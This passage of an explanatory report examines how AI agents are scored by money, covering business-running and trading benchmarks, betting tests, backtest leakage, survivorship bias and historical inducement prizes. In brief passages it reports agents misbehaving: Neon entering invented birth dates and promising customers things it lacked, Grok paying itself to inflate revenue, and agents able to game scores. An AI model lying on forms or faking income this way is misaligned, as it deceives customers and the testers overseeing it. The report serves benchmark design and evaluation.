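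### First place for doing nothing

Assuming that Andon charges nothing for an idle business, an agent that left all five of its $1,000 balances untouched would have won, with an average loss of $0 compared with $89 for Astra. It would also have done better than each of the 15 businesses, since the smallest loss among them was $18, by Astra's Exhibit Volume.

Astra came first largely because it was closest to this baseline, spending only $65 per business on advertising. Andon, quoted by Faisal, says it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) adds that, according to Andon, Astra reached this conclusion more out of pessimism than from data. The pessimism was justified, at least for these 77 hours, but a model that was pessimistic about every business would have got the same score without being able to tell good ideas from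 bad ones.

Andon didn't publish the cost of computing either. If it was $400 per business, the average in Bottleneck's second trial, the total loss would rise from $2,742 to about $8,700. The ranking might also change, although an agent that did nothing would lead by even more.

Astra's lead over Fable could easily be luck. Randomly splitting their ten results into two groups of five would produce a gap of at least $113 between the group averages about 25% of the time. Astra's lead over Neon is harder to explain by luck, since a random split would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. Even this only shows that Astra lost less money than Neon, not that it is better at business.

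A fixed target would remove the advantage of doing nothing, because an idle account never reaches $1 million, but it would also reward gambling. Andon could instead charge every business a daily fee, as Vending-Bench does. An agent that did nothing would then lose money too, but it could still come first if the others lost more. The easiest fix would be to include the do-nothing baseline on the leaderboard, where readers would see that no model had beaten it.

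### Ranking by sales

Ranked by sales, Fable would come first with 11, Neon second with one, and Astra last with none, the same as an agent that did nothing. This order seems closer to most people's idea of which agents are better at starting a business.

The two rankings conflict even more sharply for individual businesses. Fable's Same Day Funeral Programs had the highest revenue of the 15, $338, but also the biggest loss, $503, so it must have spent about $841. The permit business, Rescheck Desk, looks much more promising. It made four sales totaling $316 and lost $134, so two more sales at the same price would have made it profitable if they had added no costs.

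But an agent can inflate its sales by selling at a loss, as with the phones bought for $500 and sold for $475. Saul's paid testers suggest that agents would try something like this without prompting. Ranking by sales would work only if prices also had to cover costs, and even then an agent could spend far too much on advertising.

Astra's lack of sales is also weak evidence that it had worse ideas than Fable. According to Faisal, 1.7% of clicks on Fable's ads led to a sale, which means that it received roughly 650 clicks. Its businesses spent about $1,711 in total, the sum of their revenue and their losses, so a click can't have cost more than about $2.63. At that price, Astra's $325 of advertising would have bought about 124 clicks. If 1.7% of them had led to sales, it would have expected two sales and had a 12% chance of none:

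**0.983¹²⁴ ≈ 12%**

Astra further reduced its chances by reading the delivery rule too literally. It turned away paying customers, in one case even though a Santa actor was available in time. This caution would lower its position in a ranking by sales but may have raised it in the ranking by profit.

### More time and more money

Most new businesses spend money before they make any. Suppose an agent spends $150 setting up a business and then loses $40 a day for a week while it tries different ads. After that, it makes $15 a day.

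| Time since opening | Profit so far |
|---|---:|
| 3 days | −$270 |
| 7 days | −$430 |
| 36 days | $5 |
| 90 days | $815 |

After three days, this agent would rank below all three models in MMM-Bench, but by day 90 it would be far ahead of an agent that did nothing. A 77-hour test can't distinguish it from an agent that would keep losing $40 a day indefinitely.

A test lasting a few months would therefore be much more informative than one lasting a few days. It would also give customers time to demand refunds and depend less on the season. MMM-Bench opened less than four weeks before Christmas, which must have helped a business called Santa Picked Up but may have made advertising more expensive for the others.

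The main obstacle is the cost of computing. Bottleneck's agents each used about $133 of computing a day on average, even though they were idle most of the time. At that rate, 90 days would cost about $12,000 per business, and the agent in the example would still be losing about $118 a day. Somebody also has to watch for misconduct. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* gives the company's team size as eight, which is small for supervising 15 businesses for three months.

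A longer run can also make the result worse. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Gemini lost $6,000 at Andon's Stockholm café before GPT replaced it. The result would have looked much better after the first two weeks, which included unusual bulk orders.

More money would have made little difference within 77 hours, because even the business that lost the most of the 15 still had $497. Starting capital would matter in a longer test, because an agent needs enough sales to learn which products work. At Fable's rate, 20 sales would take nearly 1,200 clicks and cost up to $3,100, although revenue would cover some of that. A few thousand dollars per business would probably be enough for small online services. A shop with a lease needs much more, which is why Andon gave Luna $100,000.

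Starting more businesses would help as well. If future results varied as much as these did, a gap of $113 would be about twice its standard error with 12 businesses per model. That is far fewer than the hundreds of runs needed to tell some models apart in Vending-Bench.

### The missing human group

No humans took part in MMM-Bench, so there is no way to tell whether the agents ran their businesses badly or had an almost impossible task. Faisal gives a useful comparison with businesses run by people, which typically turn about 4% of clicks into sales, more than twice Fable's rate.

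But even 4% might not have been enough. Fable's average sale brought in $63, and its businesses spent about $2.63 for every click they received. The share of clicks that must lead to a sale for the business to break even is:

**spending per click ÷ revenue per sale = $2.63 ÷ $63.45 ≈ 4.1%**

A typical person with the same prices, spending and number of clicks would also have lost a little money and finished behind an agent that did nothing. This estimate is rough because the 4% presumably includes established shops with reviews and returning customers, while a good merchant might have chosen a better product or paid less for advertising.

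A proper comparison would give people the same $1,000, tools, rules and dates as the agents. Comparing an agent with beginners would test whether it can do better than someone who has never sold anything, which is a low standard, as the beginner who played the original Vending-Bench showed. To decide whether to put an agent in charge, a company would need a comparison with experienced online merchants, who should also start new brands, as the agents did.

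The testers would also have to decide whether the human group could use AI. Most people starting an online business in late 2026 would probably ask a chatbot to write their ads and build their website. If merchants with AI tools made money while the agents didn't, human judgement would still be adding something. If the merchants lost just as much, 77 hours was probably too short for anyone to make a profit.

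This comparison needs to include the cost of people's time. A merchant who works 30 hours and makes $200 has earned less than $7 an hour, but would rank far ahead of every agent if labour costs were ignored. Ignoring computing costs gives the agents a similar advantage.

### What rules against spam and fraud change

Until Bottleneck intervened, its second trial measured how much money an agent could make by any means. MMM-Bench measures how much an agent can make honestly and without contacting strangers. The ability MMM-Bench measures is more useful to nearly everyone, but an agent could have either ability without the other.

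The ban on cold outreach leaves advertising as the easiest way to find customers quickly, which probably explains why every sale came through Google Ads. The MMM-Bench score therefore depends heavily on how well an agent buys ads. The ban also rules out some respectable methods, since many founders find their first customers by writing a few personal emails. A limit of 20 individually written messages would allow this and still prevent anything like Grok's campaign.

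Requiring fast delivery stops an agent from collecting money for products that don't exist yet, although it also excludes most manufacturing. Requiring easy refunds helps only if the testers wait for customers to ask for them. Andon published its results on 5 December, about two days after the businesses stopped trading, so the scores would leave out any later refunds.

Breaking a rule should also carry a penalty. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". If lying helped Neon open accounts faster, its published losses reflect that benefit but no penalty. The testers could disqualify a business that breaks a rule, or publish the number of violations next to the profit.

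Comparing Bottleneck's trials with MMM-Bench can't show how much a ban on spam and fraud lowers an agent's earnings, because the models, budgets and tools also differed. Running the same agents with and without the ban would show this, as it would in Vending-Bench, but here the agents without the ban would be free to spam and bill real people. Testers could avoid most of the harm by requiring human approval for every outgoing message and invoice. They would still see how often each agent tried to cheat, but they wouldn't learn how many people would have paid.

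## Truth Terminal, trading contests and betting: money made from price moves

The agents in Make Me a Million-Bench struggled to find customers. An agent that trades coins or shares doesn't have this problem, because there is usually someone in the market to trade with. But prices move for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent, so over a few weeks luck can produce almost any result.

### Truth Terminal's million

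Truth Terminal, which the newsletter Metatrends credited with passing Suleyman's test, got rich because the price of a joke coin, GOAT, rose. The AI researcher Andy Ayrey built the chatbot and connected it to an X account, where it posted about an invented religion based on a vulgar 1990s internet meme. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, attribute the coin to an anonymous developer, and Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* also rejects the popular story that the bot created the coin as well as promoting it. Index.vn gives the fullest timeline.

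| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Built the chatbot and its account | Andy Ayrey |
| Gave it about $50,000 in bitcoin in July 2024 | Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist |
| Created GOAT in October 2024 and sent some to the bot's wallet | An anonymous user |
| Encouraged the bot to discuss the coin | Another user of X |
| Promoted the coin | Truth Terminal |
| Bought the coin and pushed up its price | Crypto traders |

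The wallet's GOAT holdings rose in value from $20,000 to over $500,000, according to CoinGape, and other coins, including one called Fartcoin, took the total above $1 million. Index.vn puts the wallet at $40 million six months after Andreessen's gift.

This shows little business skill, mainly because the bot didn't have to choose or buy the coin that made it rich. Coinspeaker's *Autonomous AI Bot ‘Truth Terminal’ Made Over $500K from $20K Investment* (2024) calls the $20,000 an investment in its headline, but reports that people sent several joke coins to the wallet for free. The 1-in-10 limit on turning $100,000 into $1 million applies to gamblers who stake their own money, but someone who receives free coins can't lose anything on them. People who create coins have good reason to send some to a famous account that might mention them.

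The bot attracted attention, which has some value to a business. However, Protos reports that Ayrey has admitted the bot is only semi-autonomous and often relies on human discretion, so it is unclear how much of the promotion originated with the bot.

The $1 million was also a value on paper. Many new coins trade against a pool containing both the coin and cash, or another cryptocurrency. A common type of pool keeps the product of the two amounts constant, so every sale lowers the price. Ignoring fees, someone who sells a whole holding receives:

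**cash received = paper value ÷ (1 + paper value ÷ cash in the pool)**

If the pool contains $1 million in cash, selling a holding worth $1 million on paper brings in $500,000. Selling a $40 million holding of one coin with $5 million in cash in its pool would bring in only about $4.4 million.

### Six models with $10,000 each

The research firm Nof1 tested trading more directly in its Alpha Arena contest, which gave six models $10,000 each to trade without human intervention on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. The models had to trade on numerical data alone, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. The first season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. The balances below come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

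| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −45.6% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −57.9% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −58.7% |

These figures come from a list by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, and the contest's website showed worse results. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that GPT-5 lost more than 62%. By Azhang's figures, the six models together lost about 30% of their money, and an account that never traded would have come third.

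The winner also depended on when the contest ended. At one point DeepSeek led with a profit of over $13,000, but it finished with a profit of $489. In *Zero alpha*, Ross simulated a strategy that traded at random and found that none of the models had done better.

Nof1 then ran a two-week "season 1.5" on US stocks, which ended in December 2025. ForkLog reports that Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12% and made money in all four of the season's competitions. That sounds consistent, but eight models took part. If each had an even chance of a profit in each competition, and all the results were independent, the chance that at least one model made money in all four would be:

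**1 − (15/16)⁸ ≈ 40%**

The independence assumption is rough, since every account traded during the same two weeks.

Nof1 was still preparing season two in May 2026, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). It planned to let the models search the web, think for longer and take several steps before trading. The firm's main business is a system that helps people build their own trading agents, but Azhang said that simply giving a language model money to trade is "not a thing yet".

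### How long a track record needs to be

Investors often judge a trader by the Sharpe ratio, which compares gains with the size of the swings along the way. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, define it as:

**Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) ÷ standard deviation of returns**

The risk-free return is roughly what a very safe investment pays. If a fund makes 12% a year on average, safe investments pay 4%, and the fund's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 16%, its Sharpe ratio is 0.5.

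The t-statistic measures how many standard errors the trader's average result is above zero. After *T* years, the standard error of the average yearly return is the standard deviation divided by √*T*. Dividing the average return above the risk-free rate by this standard error gives:

**t ≈ yearly Sharpe ratio × √years**

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of about 2. A trader with no skill would reach that by luck about 1 time in 44.

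| Yearly Sharpe ratio | Time needed to reach a t-statistic of 2 |
|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 4 | 3 months |
| 9.3 | 17 days |

A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would have an expected t-statistic of only about 0.2 after a contest as long as Alpha Arena's first season. Recording the balance every minute wouldn't raise it, because that divides the same gain into smaller, noisier pieces.

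The same rough check applies to Nof1's results. If an unskilled model's balance has a standard deviation of 7% a day, the standard deviation over 17 days is 7% × √17, or about 29%, so Qwen's gain of 22.3% is less than one standard deviation. One unskilled model would do at least that well about 22% of the time, and the best of six independent ones about 77% of the time. DeepSeek's fall from a profit of $13,000 suggests that the real swings were larger, which would make Qwen's win even weaker evidence of skill.

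*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, November 2026) found that the 95% confidence interval for a Sharpe ratio based on about one year of trading was typically 3.9 wide. This matches the formula, which gives 2 × 1.96 ÷ √1, or about 3.9. For a trader with a measured ratio of 1, an interval that wide runs from about −0.95 to 2.95.

### Separating skill from a rising market

A long record of profits can come from holding shares while the market rises. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what the portfolio would have earned from its exposure to the market and to common styles such as buying recent winners. If the market beats safe investments by 12%, a portfolio with a beta of 0.5 should beat them by 6% without any skill. If the portfolio beats them by 7%, its alpha is 1%.

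Wang tested six models in a total of 91 simulated runs set in three real periods: the 2020 crash and recovery, the falling market of 2022, and most of 2026. The agents started with $100,000 and could hold up to ten of 56 large US stocks. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and exposure to the market and common styles accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. A simple rule that bought rising stocks made 19.0% in 2026, while no model averaged more than 8.1%.

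Results also varied from run to run, as they did in Vending-Bench. Two runs of the same model that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

Scoring each trade separately can reveal more about a short trading period. Wang compared each of the agents' 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector on the same day. An agent with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and these agents ranked at the 54th. Seven of the 91 runs were in the top 5% and six were in the bottom 5%, so the runs gave no clear evidence of skill.

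The models were small or mid-sized and had no tools, so these results are weaker evidence about the best models of late 2026. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They gave 200 accounts $100,000 of pretend money each and ran them at live prices for seven trading days in October 2026. The accounts gained 0.6% in total, while SPY, a fund that tracks 500 large US companies, gained 1.9%. Only 35 accounts beat the fund.

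Two hundred accounts may sound like a large sample, but agents that use the same model tend to make the same choices. All 50 Opus agents bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, and five that couldn't communicate with each other bought at the same price in the same second. If *n* accounts have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only this many independent accounts:

**effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)**

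Fifty accounts with a correlation of 0.3 between them are equivalent to about 3.2 independent accounts. Adding more accounts can't make up for testing on only seven days.

### Betting on the Premier League

Betting has the advantage that every match gives a clear result within hours. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, April 2026) had AI agents bet pretend money on the 2023–24 season of English Premier League football. The agents received real odds and decades of match data, built their own forecasting models, and saw the results after each day of matches. Each of the five AI models played the season five times, and every model lost money on average.

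| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | 34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | 21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | 33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit. Gemini gained 33.7% in one run and lost everything in another, so a developer could have made it look like a very successful betting agent by publishing only the best run. Five runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they all cover the same matches.

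The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%, so someone betting at random would lose roughly £5 of every £100 staked. GPT-5.4 placed an average of 115 bets per season. A random bettor who started with £100,000 and placed that many bets of £1,000 each would lose about £5,750, or 5.8% of the starting balance. GPT-5.4 lost somewhat more than that, though its stakes varied.

The rules required at least one bet on each matchday but allowed bets of a penny. An agent that never bet more would have lost almost nothing and beaten every model's average. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it couldn't beat the bookmakers and switched to penny bets for the rest of the season, which was probably the best decision any of the agents made.

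The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to stake. If a bet has a probability *p* of winning and pays a profit of *r* for each £1 staked, the bettor should stake this share of the balance:

**share to stake = (*r* × *p* − (1 − *p*)) ÷ *r***

A bettor with a 55% chance of winning a bet that pays £1 profit for each £1 staked maximises the average growth in the logarithm of their balance by staking 10% of it. KellyBench rewards agents for the same growth. The logarithm falls without limit as the balance approaches zero, so this reward discourages the all-or-nothing bets that a fixed target such as $1 million encourages.

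The rule works badly if the bettor's estimate of *p* is wrong. Suppose the true chance is 50% and the bettor still stakes 10% each time. A win and a loss together multiply the balance by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. After 50 wins and 50 losses, the bettor has lost about 40% of the starting balance, although the bets were fair.

Some agents didn't apply the rule they had chosen. Kimi K2.5 correctly programmed a cautious version of the Kelly criterion but never used it. It lost about £114,000, or 98% of what it had left, in an accidental bet on a single match.

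Grady and colleagues also had experts from betting funds help write a 52-point checklist for judging the agents' methods. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with only 26.5% of the points. About 8% of runs with 11 to 18 points went bankrupt, compared with about 55% of runs with five or fewer. The checklist score depends less on luck than a financial score does, so it is a useful addition. But some points are for careful staking, which is bound to reduce bankruptcies. An agent that knew the checklist could also follow it without understanding the reasons behind it.

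### Backtests and models that remember the answers

KellyBench is a backtest, meaning it tests a strategy on past events. Backtests are cheap and repeatable, but a language model's training data may include the results. In one run, GPT-5.4 was about to bet on a match between Manchester City and Burnley when it recalled that City had won 3–0. It wrote that it had to rely on its forecasting model instead, and it did. A less honest agent could have adjusted the forecast to fit the result.

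Li and colleagues measured how much trading results fall when the outcomes are not in a model's training data. They tested five trading systems based on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, on US technology stocks over half-year periods in 2021 and 2024. The market rose by similar amounts in both periods, 13.8% in 2021 and 13.4% in 2024, but the systems' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in 2024 and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

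Memory is a likely explanation, since GPT-4o and two other models correctly answered over 85% of questions about past prices and market events. But the test compares only two periods, and the strategies might have suited 2021 better for other reasons. By the track-record formula, a Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4. The five systems also used the same model and traded the same group of stocks, so they aren't five independent tests. Wang notes, citing other research, that comparing results before and after a cutoff can't by itself separate leakage from skill.

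Wang tested memory more directly by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. Yet showing the model the stocks' real names didn't improve its forecasts, so a model can remember past prices without using that memory to trade. Testers should measure both what a model remembers and whether that memory affects its forecasts.

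The test data can also leak future information. Wang examined a simple rule that bought stocks after good company news and bet against them after bad news. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by date, the rule appeared to make 0.32% per trade, but it was trading at the day's closing price on news that companies released that evening. When the backtest used headlines only after their publication time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

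To keep a model from relying on remembered events, testers can use only events from after its training data ends. StockBench did this with prices from March to July 2025, and most agents failed to beat simply buying and holding shares, according to *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). But stated cutoff dates aren't always reliable. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites cases in which models knew about later events, so testers should leave a gap of some months after the stated cutoff. This gap shortens the test further, and *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites research showing that short test periods overstate how well language models trade.

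### The bots that make the news

Survivorship bias occurs when the failures in a group drop out of sight and people judge the group by its successes. Stories about bots that multiplied their money are especially prone to it, since few people write about a bot that lost $300.

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) give a rare record of an entire group of agents. Their company, DX Research Group, ran 3,505 agents that traded joke coins with its users' real money for 21 days in early 2026. The median agent finished with 49% of its stake, and 16.2% of the agents, nearly 570, made a profit. A truthful article about any one of those could have given readers the impression that the product worked.

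Each trade cost 2.3% in fees. An agent that bought and sold with its whole balance 15 times would have lost half its money even if prices had never moved:

**0.977³⁰ ≈ 50%**

The company's later agents, which mostly traded with pretend money, also did worse than people on the same exchange. In one week of August 2026, 15% of the agents made money, compared with 53% of the human traders. The human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful traders, so survivorship bias could explain part of the gap. Barton and colleagues have a commercial interest in the product, which makes these unflattering results easier to believe.

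Survivorship bias also affects backtests that use a current list of companies. An equal investment in each of Wang's 56 stocks would have gained 40.1% in 2020, while SPY gained 17.2%. That gain required no stock-picking skill, because the stocks were on the list for being among the largest companies years later. Any agent choosing from that list in a 2020 backtest had the same advantage.

Publicised results could also understate how well AI agents trade. A fund with a profitable AI strategy has every reason to keep it secret, since competitors who copied it would reduce its profits. Some agents may therefore trade well despite the public failures. The public successes aren't good evidence of this, though, because magis finds in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* that the results of publicised trading bots are indistinguishable from random.

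### Payments between related accounts

Trading volume is even easier to inflate than profit. Suppose one person controls two wallets and sells $10,000 worth of a coin back and forth between them 100 times. The market records $1 million in trades, although the same person owns the coins throughout. At a fee of 0.1% per trade, the fees total about $1,000.

Payments between agents can create false earnings in the same way. If two agents sell each other a $100 report ten times a day, each can claim revenue of $1,000 a day while their combined cash stays the same. Grok 4.5 did this on a small scale when it paid itself $5 in Bottleneck's second trial. Bottleneck noticed, but telling which payments came from customers would be much harder with thousands of anonymous wallets.

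Profit is harder to fake than revenue if the accounts include both sides, because a payment between related accounts is income for one and a cost for the other. The trick still works if the testers look at only one account. A developer could send an agent $10,000 from an unnamed wallet and call it a sale. Testers should subtract payments from related accounts:

**outside income = total receipts − receipts from related accounts**

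They would need to know which accounts the developer, its employees and its investors control, and be suspicious of large payments from unknown wallets.

A related account can also inflate the value of coins that an agent never sells. If the developer spends $100,000 on the coin in the earlier pool, which holds $1 million in cash, the pool's cash rises by 10% and its number of coins falls by a factor of 1.1, so the price rises by 21%. An agent that already held $1 million worth of the coin would appear to have made $210,000 without doing anything. Testers could prevent this by counting only what the agent receives when it sells its coins to unrelated buyers.

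## The longitude reward, the Ansari X Prize and the Netflix Prize

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever first meets a stated condition. The British Parliament offered one in 1714 for a way to find a ship's longitude, its east-west position. An inventor earned the money by showing that the method worked at sea. When testers score an AI agent in money, they use the money to measure the agent's performance rather than to reward it.

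This difference changes how people can cheat. A rich friend could raise an agent's profit by secretly buying everything in its shop, but buying a clock wouldn't make it keep better time. Prize sponsors therefore don't need to subtract subsidies or loans, two of the loopholes in Suleyman's $1 million target. They do have to protect the measurement, because a contestant might win by obtaining the answers or by being lucky on the day of the test. They also have to choose a result worth having, since a contestant can meet a technical target with something nobody will ever use.

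### The longitude reward

The size of the reward depended on accuracy, according to the text of the Act in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 3*. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so a navigator can find the longitude by comparing local time with a clock set to the time at home, and any error in the clock causes an error in the calculated position.

| Largest error allowed | Equivalent clock error | Reward |
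|---|---:|---:|
| 1 degree (60 geographical miles) | 4 minutes | £10,000 |
| Two-thirds of a degree | 2 minutes 40 seconds | £15,000 |
| Half a degree | 2 minutes | £20,000 |

The test was a voyage from Britain to the West Indies, which took about six weeks. To win the full £20,000, a clock could gain or lose only about three seconds a day:

**120 seconds ÷ 42 days ≈ 2.9 seconds a day**

John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, took his first sea clock to Lisbon in 1736. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, on the way home he correctly told the officers that they had mistaken one headland for another and were 60 miles off course. History Today's *Longitude* cites newly found documents suggesting that on the outward voyage the clock's error was far too large to win the prize. A judge who saw only one leg could have concluded either that the clock worked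 or that it failed.

Harrison spent 19 years on his third clock, then asked the Board of Longitude, which administered the reward, to test a fourth, a large watch now called H4. His son William took it to Jamaica in 1761. The Naval Historical Society of Australia gives the watch's error as five seconds, after allowing for its declared rate, the amount it was known to gain or lose each day. This allowance is fair only if the maker declares the rate beforehand, because changing the assumed rate by one second a day would change the result of a six-week voyage by 42 seconds.

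The Board decided that the test was insufficient. One problem was that nobody knew Jamaica's longitude very precisely. Ocean Navigator finds that charts and manuals of the period misplaced Port Royal by 32 to 60 seconds of time. Since the reference longitude might have been a minute out, the test couldn't confirm that H4's error was only five seconds. But even an error of 65 seconds would have been well within the two-minute limit, so this uncertainty alone was a poor reason to deny that H4 had passed.

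The Board prepared the second trial better by sending the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne ahead to Barbados to determine the island's longitude from observations of Jupiter's moons. H4 arrived in 1764 with an error of 39.2 seconds, about a third of what the Act allowed.

In 1765, the Board recommended paying Harrison £10,000 once he explained how H4 worked, and the other £10,000, less earlier payments, once other makers showed they could produce similar watches. Parliament made these conditions law. Harrison took the watch apart for the Board's experts and received the first half. Maskelyne, by then Astronomer Royal, tested H4 at Greenwich for ten months from May 1766, and it did badly, though Harrison disputed the results. Harrison then made one copy instead of the two the Board wanted, and appealed to Parliament and the King. Parliament granted him £8,750 in 1773, when he was 80. This brought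 his total receipts over 36 years, including research grants, to £23,065.

### Unfair delay or a reasonable demand

Gould (1995) argues that the second half of the reward was "legally and morally" Harrison's more than ten years before he got it. The Act specified one voyage, H4 had passed on two, and the Board added its conditions afterwards. The conditions were also expensive to meet. According to *James Short and John Harrison*, when commissioners asked for duplicates in 1763, Harrison said he couldn't afford the workmen.

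The best defence of the Board is in *The historian and the longitude* (Oxford University Press, 2017). The Act set a single voyage as the test but also required the method to be "practicable and useful at sea", and the Board doubted that the voyage alone could show this. One superb watch could guide only one ship, so the Board wanted to know whether moderately competent makers could produce more of them in a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. It had also been fairly generous to Harrison before then, giving him £4,000 in grants by 1760, when the Astronomer Royal earned £100 a year.

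A written explanation might not have answered the Board's question. *James Short and John Harrison* compares Harrison with the telescope makers of his day, who struggled to describe how they polished their mirrors. The astronomer William Herschel worked for years on a treatise about polishing but never finished it. Some skills are hard to put into words, so a successful copy by someone else is much better evidence than a description.

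Later events partly support both sides. The watchmaker Larcum Kendall built a copy of H4, for which the Board paid him £500, so at least one other expert could make it. But H4 never went into regular production, and the English makers John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw developed the quite different design that ships eventually used.

The Board wanted to know whether the same watch would succeed again and whether different people could make such watches. Two good voyages had largely answered the first question by 1765, since a watch that kept good time on only one voyage in five would pass twice in a row just 1 time in 25. The second question was sensible, but Parliament should have made this a requirement in the 1714 Act. A sponsor who adds conditions after somebody has succeeded gives future inventors a reason not to try. Parliament rewrote the criteria after Harrison's final payment, according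 to Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude*.

### Two flights in two weeks

To win the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, a team had to send a craft above 100 kilometres (62 miles) carrying a pilot and the weight of two other people, then do it again with the same craft within two weeks. The team could replace no more than 10% of the craft's mass between flights, not counting propellant.

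The Ansari X Prize organisers wanted to encourage space tourism, and a tour company would have no use for a rocket that needs rebuilding after every trip. If a craft could fly again within two weeks with few new parts, each extra flight should cost little more than the fuel and some labour.

SpaceShipOne, which Burt Rutan designed and the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid for, won with flights on 29 September and 4 October 2004. The Seattle Times' *Houston, we have a winner* (2004) reported that the second flight reached nearly 70 miles and that the repeat proved the craft could take people to space "over and over". Two flights can't prove quite that much. A craft with a 5% chance of crashing on each flight would complete both about 90% of the time:

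**0.95² ≈ 90%**

No tour company could operate with such a high risk. The rules also didn't directly measure the cost of a flight. Smithsonian's *October 4, 2004* claims only that the consecutive flights showed the craft was reusable.

SpaceShipOne cost an estimated $30 million, three times the prize. If the organisers had ranked teams by profit, Rutan's team would have placed below any team that spent nothing, because it lost about $20 million. The loss doesn't matter to the prize as a test of the craft, because the rocket reached space regardless of who paid for it. Allen's subsidy would be a serious problem only if somebody cited the prize as evidence that private spaceflight was profitable.

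The teams together spent more than $100 million. The sponsor got at least ten dollars of research for every dollar of prize money, but some teams spent millions and won nothing.

### The Netflix Prize and its hidden scores

In October 2006, Netflix (2006) offered $1 million for a program that could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Entrants received over 100 million ratings, each from one to five stars, to develop their programs. They then had to predict another 2.8 million ratings that Netflix kept secret.

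Netflix measured accuracy by the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

**RMSE = √(sum of (predicted rating − actual rating)² ÷ number of ratings)**

If a program's three predictions are wrong by zero, one and two stars, its RMSE is √((0 + 1 + 4) ÷ 3), or about 1.29. This is higher than the average error of one star because squaring gives larger errors more weight. Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9525, and the target was 90% of that, or 0.8572.

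Netflix randomly divided the secret ratings into a quiz set and a test set, without telling entrants which ratings were in which. It published every team's score on the quiz set but awarded the prize on the test set. This guards against mistaking luck for improvement. If a team submits 100 equally good versions of its program, one will do best on the quiz set by chance, but that advantage should disappear on the test set. Teams could make many attempts. The 2006 rules allowed one a week, while an entrant's account in Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* gives the limit as one a day.

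The winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, scored 0.8554 on the quiz set and 0.8567 on the test set, which decided the prize. The test score was slightly worse, but Cinematch also did worse on the test set than on the quiz set, where it scored 0.9514. The team's improvement over Cinematch was 10.09% on the quiz set and 10.06% on the test set, so almost none of it came from tuning the program to the public scores.

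The Ensemble, a rival team, led the public leaderboard by 0.01% when the contest closed in July 2009, according to Slashdot's *Netflix Prize Contest Ends, Down To the Wire*. On the hidden test set, it and BellKor both scored 0.8567 to the four decimal places that Netflix used. BellKor won because the rules favored the earlier entry, and it had submitted 20 minutes sooner. A prize with one winner needs a tiebreaker, but winning this way doesn't show that BellKor's program was better, and a benchmark can report a tie.

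Netflix never used the full winning method, which combined hundreds of separate predictions. Netflix's engineers later said the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the work of running it. Customers were also moving from DVDs to streaming, which made star ratings less important. Netflix did adopt two simpler methods from an entry that won a $50,000 progress prize in 2007.

The rules set no limit on complexity, and the judges only had to check that a team's code and description could have produced its predictions. Teams achieved an improvement of more than 8.5% in the first 18 months, and the last percentage point and a half took almost as long, so a lower target might have given Netflix a simpler program much sooner. Netflix could also have limited the computing a program used. The Board of Longitude, which feared getting an equally impractical result, held back half the money. Netflix still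 paid its winners in full, which was fairer because they had done exactly what it asked.

### Answers on a public website

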